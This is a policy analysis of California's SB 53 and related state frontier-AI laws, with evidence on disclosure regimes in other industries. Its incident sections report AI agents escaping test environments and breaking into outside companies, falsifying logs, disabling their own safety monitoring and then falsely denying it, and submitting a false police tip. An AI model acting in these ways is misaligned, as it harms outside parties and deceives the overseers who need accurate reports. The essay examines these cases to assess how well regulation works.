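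The second element is that the deception happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena also read it this way and thought the element was arguably met. News reports have described the exclusion too broadly. KQED, for example, wrote that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Under that reading, a developer could avoid the fourth category by calling any risky internal work an evaluation. OpenAI's best reply is that its test prompted models to find complex ways around security, so some subversion of controls was to be expected. But the test was supposed to stay inside its environment, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it was meant to test whether agents would falsify their logs.

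The last element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that autonomous hacking ability raises the possible harm from AI agents, but so do most improvements in AI. A break-in that injured nobody and cost little is also far less severe than the mass deaths or billion-dollar losses that the law is meant to address.

A good argument on the other side is that this incident involved two of the law's three routes to catastrophe: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. It fell short only in scale. OpenAI called the breach an "unprecedented cyber incident" and wrote that it implied "theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". In saying so, OpenAI came close to conceding that the breach demonstrated a greater risk than the company had previously shown.

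The law doesn't specify the baseline for judging whether risk increased. If the baseline is the company's previous risk assessment, an escape the company hadn't expected could well count as an increase. If it is what other frontier models could already do, it's less clear whether the escape counts. By September there was a reasonable case that the breach met all the elements, and only the last was in serious doubt.

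The breach would have been much easier to classify under the July 2025 draft. That version made deception reportable whether or not it demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. It also covered loss of control that damaged property, which might have included the harm to Hugging Face's systems. Reports would have gone to the attorney general, who can enforce the law, rather than to Cal OES, which cannot.

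### What the state concluded

Two Assembly committees held a joint hearing on August 10, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. METR and Redwood had not yet published their findings on the faked logs when he testified, so his conclusion did not reflect the best public evidence of deception. The agency's spokesperson still defended the law's narrow scope in a statement for Mission Local's September article.

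Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Compliance is hard to judge partly because the developer first decides whether an event qualifies. If it wrongly decides that an event doesn't, Cal OES receives no report to check. Arnold and Llerena add that deciding whether an incident involved deception or increased risk often takes more information that incident reporting is supposed to produce.

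In this case, a report to Cal OES might have added little. OpenAI had connected the attack to its own models by July 21, so if the law applied, the report would have been due by August 5. The company's public statement came sooner and contained far more than the four required items, and an incident report would have been confidential. But Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack. If the agents had broken into a company that never noticed, OpenAI could more easily have stayed silent.

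Voluntary disclosure also let OpenAI limit what outsiders examined. METR and Redwood could study only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. The public therefore learned much more about the agents' behavior than about OpenAI's. Nathan Calvin of Encode called it "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

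An SB 53 report wouldn't have answered that question either, since it doesn't have to include when a company first noticed a problem. The attorney general's investigation might, because he can demand internal records. He has not publicly accused OpenAI of failing to report a critical safety incident.

European law might not have required a report either. The code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting cyberattacks, but the AI Act only counts an event as a serious incident if it leads to one of four kinds of harm. Exposure of personal data might count as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, though in July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken any data about Hugging Face's customers. If the incident did qualify, OpenAI would have had to give the AI Office a root-cause analysis covering much of what METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

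### The other incidents of 2026

When KQED reported on the breach in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed that a model had escaped its test environment. KQED warned that the other developers' silence didn't mean they had had no incidents. In August, Meta confirmed a break-in by one of its models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's models had done the same, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

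Other incidents took months to become known. Mission Local cites a Reuters report from early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, according to *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026).

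| Incident | When it happened | When it became known |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | September |
| OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare portal | June | September, when the government was told |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | By mid-July | July |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | Anthropic reports it about two months later |

The delay was shortest in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had detected and announced the attack. In the other cases in the table, the delay was much longer than the 15 days California allows for reporting a critical safety incident, but none of those cases clearly qualified as one.

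Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. If that is right, the fourth category can't apply to these incidents, because it requires deception regardless of how many companies the models broke into.

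Two later cases at OpenAI fit the fourth category better, though they did far less visible harm. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The main question would again be whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, which OpenAI can't easily rule out without explaining why it happened.

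### Whether the threshold should be this high

Cal OES's spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". This is a fair description of the law, and the limit is sensible because an office concerned with catastrophic risk would have no special reason to know if criminals stole an AI company's payroll records.

But at Hugging Face the models themselves carried out the attack. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature wrote that incident reporting should help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge in frontier artificial intelligence models that may pose a threat". Agents that escape a test and break into another company come close to that description. Another finding mentions monitoring AI's effects after deployment, which suggests that legislators had mainly released models in mind. But an incident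 report must specify whether the incident involved internal use, so they clearly expected some incidents to happen inside companies.

Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 a strong law, but later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. By then even OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53.

The best argument for requiring increased catastrophic risk is that it keeps out trivial reports that could otherwise flood Cal OES. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every such attempt were reportable, the important reports would be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones.

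However, the number of serious incidents looks manageable. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If five developers each reported 19 cases, Cal OES would receive 95 short statements. Before the law passed, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that it might cost the agency low millions of dollars a year, which should pay for enough staff to read the statements. A duty to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the company would have covered every break-in described here but not ordinary cheating on tests.

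The harder objection is that wider reporting could discourage testing. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of dangerous capabilities, the kind safety researchers want companies to run. A company that runs fewer such tests, or watches its agents less closely, will have fewer incidents to report. California's deadline makes this worse because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may never have to report anything. Arnold and Llerena see the same incentive when the law requires companies to report risk assessments but sets no minimum for them.

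This is a good reason to keep the exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception, but a weaker reason to exempt a test that harms another company. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. The current system also discourages candour, because companies that disclose incidents voluntarily attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. OpenAI published its account in July, and within two months the attorney general was investigating the company. Requiring every developer to report incidents would at least remove the advantage of staying silent, provided officials could find unreported incidents.

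## The objection that these laws regulate procedure and not risk

According to Cal OES, OpenAI's agents could break into another company without OpenAI having to report it. Some critics think the overall design of the state laws leads to such results. They argue that a developer can comply fully with these laws without making its models any safer.

### The argument in steps

The objection has four premises and a conclusion:

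1. The laws set no minimum level of safety.
2. A company can therefore promise very little and still comply.
3. A company that has promised more can withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework.
4. Nobody checks whether companies do what they say.
5. So a company can comply fully without reducing the risk from its models.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal safety standards, makes all four points about SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. It adds that the act does not require developers to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk they find in a model already in use.

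Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* supports the first and fourth premises. It scores SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale, and the act does not reach the top level on any of them. It rates transparency, security and cooperation as "partial", and five principles, including safety and accountability, as only "vague". The analysis concludes that the act "merely provides disclosure of intentions".

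People who want less regulation make a similar complaint. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* says that, according to some, SB 53 penalises "paperwork" and formalities instead of harmful outcomes. The columnist then reveals that ChatGPT wrote most of that passage, agrees with it, and says government should regulate AI "as little as possible". ARI starts from much the same premise but wants more regulation. So even if the objection is right, it doesn't settle whether to strengthen these laws or repeal them.

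### Testing the premises against the statutes

The first premise is true of all three states. ARI's paper presents New York's RAISE Act as a better model because the act banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but the 2026 amendment removed that ban, so the objection now applies to New York too.

ARI imagines a company announcing that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That might not comply with the act, which requires a framework to describe the company's approach to reducing the risks its tests reveal. The attorney general could argue that a company with no approach hasn't described one, though a court might disagree because the act's wording is loose. Few companies would try this, because anyone harmed by the model could later read the announcement to a jury. A more likely problem is vague wording, such as a promise to test "as appropriate", which sounds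 respectable but is almost impossible to break.

The third premise is about half right. A company has to publish and justify any material change, and the new text doesn't excuse earlier breaches of the old one. But no official has to accept the justification, so the main consequence of weakening a commitment is bad publicity. Companies can survive that, as Anthropic did after weakening its commitment to pause.

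ARI says the act provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", which is a weaker claim than "nobody checks". It expects enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and probably to reach only "fairly egregious cases". The first accusation under SB 53 fits that forecast, because it came from a watchdog group that compared OpenAI's framework with its safety report. It also shows that publication lets outsiders do some checking at no cost to the state, but only when the breach is visible in published documents. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

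SB 53 requires more than the "disclosure of intentions" Stanford describes. It also makes large developers publish the results of their risk assessments and follow their own frameworks. Some of the low marks are for subjects the act was never meant to address. One of the two zeros, for example, is for data stewardship, which includes intellectual property rights in training data.

The conclusion still follows from the corrected premises, because it concerns only what the laws permit. The replies mostly address how many companies will do only the minimum, which is a separate question.

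### What defenders expect disclosure to do

Defenders expect companies to behave differently when their promises are public and breaking them is illegal. Brookings accepts that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do but suggests the bigger change may be cultural, as investors and business customers come to expect risk assessments. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores compares New York's act, which he sponsored, to cybersecurity laws that make companies run security programmes, document them and report breaches. He says those laws "formalized what responsible companies already do".

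If so, the benefit has to come from less responsible companies, or from responsible ones that are tempted to break their commitments. Suppose an executive wants to cut a promised four-week test to one week to meet a launch date. The safety team can now say that this would be illegal, which is a much stronger argument than the one it had before 2026, that it would look bad. But the argument works only if the promise is precise enough for a violation to be clear, and the company's lawyers know this, so they have a reason to keep the framework vague.

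Another defence is that disclosure produces evidence for later rules. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also prefers rules built around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". It argues that legislators need the filings because the field has no agreed standards on dangerous behaviour.

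Reason Foundation also points out the main weakness of this defence. Large developers file quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed, and unless Cal OES analyses them well, the result could be "bureaucratic sludge" that hides the real risks. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's follow-up to the California report, says the state still needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Many gaps of that kind would undermine a law whose main product is evidence.

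Defenders also say that detailed rules would be worse. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that governments should begin with mandatory transparency because AI develops too quickly for such rules to keep up. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, use a ban on using race as a variable in AI systems to show how a fixed rule can fail. A model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, and the ban can get in the way of developers who are looking for the bias.

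Fixed numbers in a law also become outdated. Reason Foundation says that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency would improve eightfold in four years, so a model that once took 10^26 operations to train would take about 1.25 × 10^25. A safety standard tied to today's methods could become outdated just as quickly, but the computing threshold in the disclosure laws will too.

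This argument works well against detailed technical rules but less well against general ones. A duty of reasonable care doesn't become outdated, because what counts as reasonable changes with what engineers know. But it is vague, as Governor Hochul complained. A duty to act on a catastrophic risk that the company has found would also become outdated slowly. Coglianese and Crum themselves accept fixed rules where the right response is obvious, such as requiring a chatbot to offer a crisis hotline when a user asks how to self-harm.

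The last defence is that narrow laws can pass and survive politically. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, despite federal opposition to state AI laws. New York is a partial counterexample. Bores reports that most Republicans and nearly every Democrat supported the RAISE Act when it passed both houses. That version still banned unsafe releases, and the governor wanted a narrower one.

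Although California's law is narrow, it immediately became a top target in Washington, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. It remains in force, whereas Colorado replaced its broader AI Act after two lawsuits. The political defence therefore has some support, but from very few cases.

### Management-based regulation

Academic work on regulation offers a better way to judge these laws than asking whether they are "only paperwork". Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, point out that a regulator can intervene at three stages of a company's work:

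- A technology-based rule tells the company how to act, for example by requiring a certain type of refrigerator in a meat plant.
- A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a maximum level of Salmonella in the meat.
- A management-based rule makes the company plan. It must work out where contamination could enter its own process, set a limit at each of those points, monitor them and keep records, and inspectors check the plan and the records.

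Coglianese and Lazer class disclosure alone as an "elementary" form of management-based regulation, and only when it is meant to change how managers behave and not just to inform the public. SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to write a plan on specified subjects and then follow it.

The approach makes most sense when the government can't cheaply measure the harm it wants to prevent, which rules out a performance standard, and when companies are too varied or change too quickly for one technical rule to suit them all. Its success then depends on whether the state can make poor planning, or ignoring the plan, cost a company more than it saves. Coglianese and Lazer distinguish four situations according to what a company would do anyway. The AI examples in the table are invented.

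| Without a law, the company would | The state must enforce | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, and act on the plan | Nothing | Testing a coding agent for faults that would drive customers away |
| Not plan, but act on anything it found | Planning | Never looking for a security hole that it would gladly close |
| Plan, but not act on costly findings | Action, with planning open to view | Finding that a model can help with pathogens, but leaving out filters that would annoy paying biologists |
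| Neither plan nor act | Both | Ignoring a danger that falls entirely on outsiders |

They think the last situation is probably the most common. They also warn that enforcing only the action can backfire. In their example, a company thinks a study of its own operations has a 10% chance of revealing an improvement worth $1 million, so it would pay up to $100,000 for the study. But suppose the study also has a 10% chance of revealing a danger that the regulator will make the company spend $2 million to fix. The study's expected value is then 0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million, a loss of $100,000, so the company prefers not to do the study.

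SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because it strictly requires developers to follow their frameworks but sets only loose requirements for what the frameworks contain. A developer that has promised to fix every danger its tests reveal therefore has a reason to promise fewer tests.

### Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI

Harm from frontier AI is clearly difficult to measure. Catastrophes are rare, tests are immature, and Coglianese and Crum note that general-purpose models have so many uses that a uniform performance test would be hard to apply.

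Frontier AI meets the variety condition only in part. The federal chemical safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer studied covered more than 25,000 facilities, from drug manufacturers to sewage works, while the fullest duties in the frontier laws fall on a handful of companies that build broadly similar models. However, Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as variety, and AI changes quickly. A technical rule that would suit most of these companies today might not suit any of them in two years.

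The small number of companies also makes close supervision easier. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance, while the United States, with fewer resources for each site, reviewed them afterwards. A state that receives only a few frontier frameworks could study each one before it took effect, though none of the three laws requires this.

The states' ability to judge the frameworks is more doubtful. Coglianese and Lazer describe federal meat inspectors who could tell whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Judging a frontier framework takes people who understand tests for biological risk or deceptive behaviour. California has begun to attract some. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at Cal OES. But another of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the original California report,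 has gone to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI. The R Street column predicts this pattern, arguing that most people with the skills to regulate AI would rather earn more at an AI company.

Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that justify management-based regulation also make it hard to enforce. If nobody can measure a risk well, even skilled reviewers would struggle to tell a good plan for reducing it from a bad one. Food regulators can partly get around this by testing meat samples for bacteria, but AI regulators have no comparably good test for catastrophic risk.

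The remaining condition is penalties, and the deterrent effect of SB 53 depends heavily on how courts count violations. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $38 million every four weeks. If finishing a promised four-week test delayed a launch and cost 2% of that revenue, the company would lose about $770,000. With a 20% chance of being caught and a single $1 million fine, the expected penalty for skipping the test would be only $200,000. If a court instead counted each of 60 days as a separate violation, the expected penalty would be $12 million, far more than the cost of the delay. Lawsuits and lost reputation would add to either figure.

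On this theory, the states chose a suitable type of regulation for frontier AI but enacted a weak version of it, with few criteria for a good plan and, outside Illinois, no regular checks. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may simply "go through the motions". Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, are cautious about the approach in general. They find it can yield positive results, but probably not large or reliable enough to make it the mainstay of environmental protection.

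### Three claims that need different evidence

The objection that "these laws regulate paperwork" can mean that the duties are procedural in form, that they haven't reduced risk so far, or that they can't reduce it. People often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

The claim about form is mostly true, as anyone can check by reading the statutes. It would be false if a law forbade the release of models above a danger level set by the state, but none of the three laws does. The duty to follow a published framework comes closest to an exception.

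Nobody can yet say whether the laws have reduced risk. Only California's is in force, and it took effect 11 months ago. Good evidence would show whether developers now test for longer, add safeguards earlier or delay more releases than they would have without the law. Separating the law's effect from that of the European code of practice will be hard, because mostly the same companies follow both.

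The break-ins of 2026 don't show that the law failed. If AI agents did three times as much work as the year before and broke into outside systems twice as many times, the rate per task would have fallen by a third. Companies that disclose more will also appear to have more incidents. Similarly, longer and more detailed frameworks don't show that the law succeeded.

The claim that disclosure can't reduce risk is much stronger, and a single counterexample would refute it. Internal records might show that a company ran a test only because its framework had become binding, or a legislature might use the filings to write a rule that reduced risk. To defend the claim, a critic would have to show that companies cut their promises back to what they would have done anyway and that officials never act on what they learn. Both could be true, but planning and disclosure duties have preceded improvements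 in some other industries, so it would be surprising if they could never help here.

ARI's objection is more limited. It calls SB 53 "a good first step" but opposes making it the national standard. It argues that such a law can't reduce risk enough, which is harder to refute because whether a reduction is enough depends on how large the risk is.

### False reassurance

A weak law could do harm if people relied on it. Legislators might consider the problem solved, or the public might assume that the state had checked a model before its release.

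Employees are the most concrete case. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer who knew only that the law protects whistleblowers might report a danger and then learn that the special protection covers only staff responsible for safety incidents. That engineer would have been safer understanding the law accurately, or possibly with no law at all.

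There is less evidence that officials feel reassured. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough", and the law's author soon compared it unfavourably with SB 1047. The public may feel more reassured. A simple survey could check this by asking Californians whether the state tests AI models before release. If many wrongly said it does, that would support the critics.

### Whether disclosure displaces stronger law

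Another worry is that a disclosure law uses up the political will for anything stricter. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed three building blocks: safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways of making companies comply. The states have since enacted most of the registration and reporting measures, some of the compliance measures and none of the safety standards.

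New York provides the best evidence of displacement, since the amendment that removed its ban borrowed much of California's wording. Without SB 53 to copy, Hochul might have kept some version of the ban. But she might instead have vetoed the whole act, as Newsom did with SB 1047, in which case the California model allowed the act to become law.

The order of events in California counts against the theory that disclosure laws displace stricter ones. SB 1047 was vetoed a year before SB 53 passed, so SB 53 can't have displaced it. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment described the new focus on transparency as partly a response to the controversy over SB 1047.

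Legislators have also gone beyond disclosure. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set and notes that Illinois requires audits, which no other American jurisdiction does. Illinois added this requirement nine months after SB 53 became law. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California now wants mandatory audits too, as do dozens of countries. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would go further, though it would override the state laws.

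Reason Foundation says that if the filings become routine checklists, legislators may turn to "heavier tools", meaning a stricter law. Legislators would first have to learn that the filings were empty, and SB 53 does not provide for showing them the quarterly summaries.

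## What disclosure and incident reporting achieved in other industries

Other industries have had disclosure duties for decades, and researchers have tested whether some of these duties reduced harm, with mixed results. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2018) quotes a 2014 research review that found a "paucity of data supporting the efficacy of such policies".

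In 2011 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure". They were writing mainly about the forms that ordinary people get when they borrow money or agree to medical treatment, which most don't read and many couldn't use if they did. Their criticism applies less to frontier AI laws, because the main readers of the disclosures are officials, researchers and journalists.

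### Mines and restaurants

The best evidence that disclosure can prevent injuries comes from American mines. In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia. Inspectors had cited the mine for more than 600 safety violations in the previous 18 months, according to State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law. Mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, must now include injuries and safety citations in their financial reports. They must also file a separate notice whenever they receive an "imminent danger order", issued for particularly serious breaches.

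Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners didn't. The records were already on a government website, so the comparison could isolate the effect of repeating them where investors would look. The sample included 151 SEC-registered owners, according to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. At the mines whose owners had to report, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, relative to the other mines. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* adds that the safety gains came with a 0.9% fall in productivity.

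Government inspectors issue the citations, so the mines can't have produced the whole improvement by leaving injuries unrecorded. But the disaster might have made publicly listed companies more careful even without the new filings. The two groups of mines also already differed. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) found that safety in coal mines gets much worse under publicly listed owners. Comparing changes over time accounts for a constant gap between the groups, but not for a gap that was already closing.

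It is also unclear how the filings changed behaviour. Chicago Booth reports that a company's share price typically fell 1.4 percentage points more when an imminent danger order appeared in an SEC filing as well as on the government website. But *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* found no market reaction to coal companies' periodic safety disclosures. Both results could be right, because an imminent danger order is rarer and more alarming than a table of citations in a quarterly report. Woody criticises the duty for not covering mines whose owners aren't registered with the SEC.

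Restaurant hygiene grades were for years the standard example of successful disclosure. In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced letter grades for restaurants to display. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared hospital admissions for food poisoning there and in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that the grades had cut admissions by 20%. A later analysis by Simon, Leslie and colleagues (2005) put the fall at 13.1%. Restaurants had a good reason to improve, because revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C, according to the Transparency Policy Project. It also reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003.

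Ho and colleagues found that the effect on health disappears with better data. They extended the hospital records to cover 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses. A large salmonella outbreak, apparently caused mainly by contamination at one egg ranch, had hit Southern California before grading began, and cases were already falling. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades. Jin and Leslie's method also produced an "effect" of about the same size in the rest of Southern California, where no county had introduced grading in those years. Once Ho and colleagues corrected the method, the effect in Los Angeles was indistinguishable from zero.

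They did not retest the findings that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades, so restaurants may well have become cleaner. Later surveys also support grading. Food Safety Magazine reports that agencies that graded restaurants had 61% fewer outbreaks on average than those that didn't. But agencies choose whether to grade, and the ones that do may be better run in other ways.

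The same mistake would be easy to make with AI. Developers disclosed an unusual number of break-ins in 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. If there are fewer break-ins in 2027, the laws might be the reason, but so might better test environments that companies would have built anyway.

### Stolen data and toxic chemicals

Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty US states passed laws requiring organisations to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison using Federal Trade Commission data in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* and found that the laws reduced identity theft by about 6.1%.

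*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) covers two decades and estimates the effect of each kind of provision separately. It compares each state with a weighted mix of other states.

| Provision | Change in reports of identity theft |
|---|---|
| The organisation must notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| The duty also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Basic duty to notify the people affected, or a right to sue | About 3–5% fewer |
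| The organisation must give notice even if it judges the risk to be low | About 5% more |

These figures count reports of identity theft, which may not track thefts exactly. People who have just received a notice may watch their accounts more closely and complain more often, which would make a law look less effective than it is. The largest effects, however, are surprisingly big. Romanosky and colleagues estimated that no more than 30% of known identity thefts came from corporate breaches. If that share still held, a 10% fall in all identity theft would mean that notifying a regulator prevented about a third of the thefts that breaches cause.

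These laws are usually said to work because companies that fear losing customers improve their security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested this on Home Depot, a hardware chain from which thieves took 56 million card numbers in 2014. It compared sales over 20 weeks at 188 stores that had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with sales at 114 stores that didn't. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, sales should have fallen most where Lowe's was close, but the study found no evidence of a fall.

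The test can't rule out a moderate loss. The margin of error on sales allows a fall of about 16%, although the figures for store visits make a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The data also cover only one bank's debit-card purchases. Still, Home Depot warned investors about lawsuits and repair costs but didn't mention losing customers.

The Toxics Release Inventory has required American factories to publish their releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. Reported releases fell steeply over the following decade, and supporters credit the publicity. But factories often estimate their own releases, so a change in method can lower the reported figure without any change in actual releases. A factory that drops just below the reporting threshold also disappears from the totals, though it may still be releasing chemicals. And because the requirement took effect nationwide at once, it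 is hard to find similar factories that didn't have to report for comparison.

A newer reporting requirement offers somewhat better evidence. In 2010 the United States began requiring thousands of industrial facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Tomar (2021) found that facilities then cut emissions by 7.9%, apparently because managers could see for the first time how their emissions compared with those of similar plants.

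### Incident reporting in aviation, medicine and driving

There is less evidence on incident reporting. Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and credited the systems with safer flying, recalls of unsafe medical products and faster discovery of faults in vehicle software. They didn't estimate how many injuries the systems prevented. That would be difficult because aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control all improved while pilots were filing reports, and there was no similar airline industry without reporting for comparison.

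In aviation, pilots and others can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to a system that NASA runs with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports can rise because flying has become more dangerous or because pilots have become more willing to report.

Makers and importers of medical devices, and facilities that use the devices, must report harmful events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors and patients may also report them. These reports can reveal rare faults that trials were too small to detect, but doctors and patients often do not report.

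The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered developers of automated driving systems to report crashes within one day. Fast reporting matters because many cars run the same software, so a fault that causes one crash could soon cause others. Similarly, when an AI model fails, thousands of customers may be using the same model.

### Comparable data

Disclosure works best when readers can rank companies. Diners can compare restaurants' letter grades, and plant managers can compare plants' carbon dioxide emissions in tonnes. But even simple grades can be unreliable. Ho and colleagues cite earlier research that found New York restaurant inspectors differed so much in their scoring that a grade was a poor indicator of conditions in the kitchen.

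Frontier AI mostly fails this condition. Each developer sets its own danger thresholds and largely decides for itself whether an event counts as a critical safety incident. The reports also lack a base rate. Gailmard and colleagues warn that officials can learn little about risk from a count of harmful events unless they know how much people used the product. Suppose two developers each report ten break-ins by their agents, but one ran its agents for a million hours and the other for 50 million. The first developer's agents broke in 50 times as often, yet the reports would look the same. SB 53 doesn't require an incident report to include hours of use, although developers probably already track them to bill customers and manage their computers.

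Publishing comparable numbers can also do harm if companies can improve them without improving safety. Ho and colleagues cite a study that found that publishing the death rates of heart surgery patients made people worse off overall, because hospitals became more selective about whom they treated. An AI developer could similarly improve its published record by avoiding tests its models were likely to fail.

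### An audience able to act

Information changes behaviour only if someone can act on it without too much difficulty. Diners could go to another restaurant. Investors could sell mining shares, and Chicago Booth reports that mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when an imminent danger order appeared in an SEC filing. Home Depot's customers could have switched to Lowe's after the breach, but evidently few thought it was worth the trouble.

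In frontier AI, published frameworks meet this condition better than incident reports do. Watchdog groups have already used a framework to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules. Business customers can switch models fairly easily, but, like Home Depot's customers, they may not care about a danger that falls mostly on other people. Incident reports are confidential, so the public will see only anonymised totals.

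Anonymity makes disclosure less of a deterrent. When the US workplace safety agency sent local newspapers press releases about companies that had broken safety rules, other companies nearby complied better and had fewer injuries, according to Johnson (2020). A yearly summary that names nobody is unlikely to worry a company's competitors, but it could still help them if it described how an incident happened in enough detail for them to check their own systems. The greenhouse gas result suggests that comparison with others in the same industry can be useful even when customers ignore it.

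### Frequent events and near misses

Researchers could measure the effect of mine disclosures because mining injuries are common, but disasters of the kind the frontier AI laws define are rare. If a law reduced some type of incident by a fifth, researchers comparing equal periods before and after it took effect would need about 350 incidents in the first period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. With one catastrophe every ten years, that period would have to last 3,500 years.

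Ho and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grading for Seattle and King County, they found that hospital admissions for food poisoning varied so much by chance that even a 20% effect would have been hard to detect. They therefore included less severe cases when they studied Los Angeles. The county averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella in the late 1990s, compared with 1,701 laboratory-confirmed illnesses. The larger numbers made the estimates more precise and helped to show that the famous result was wrong.

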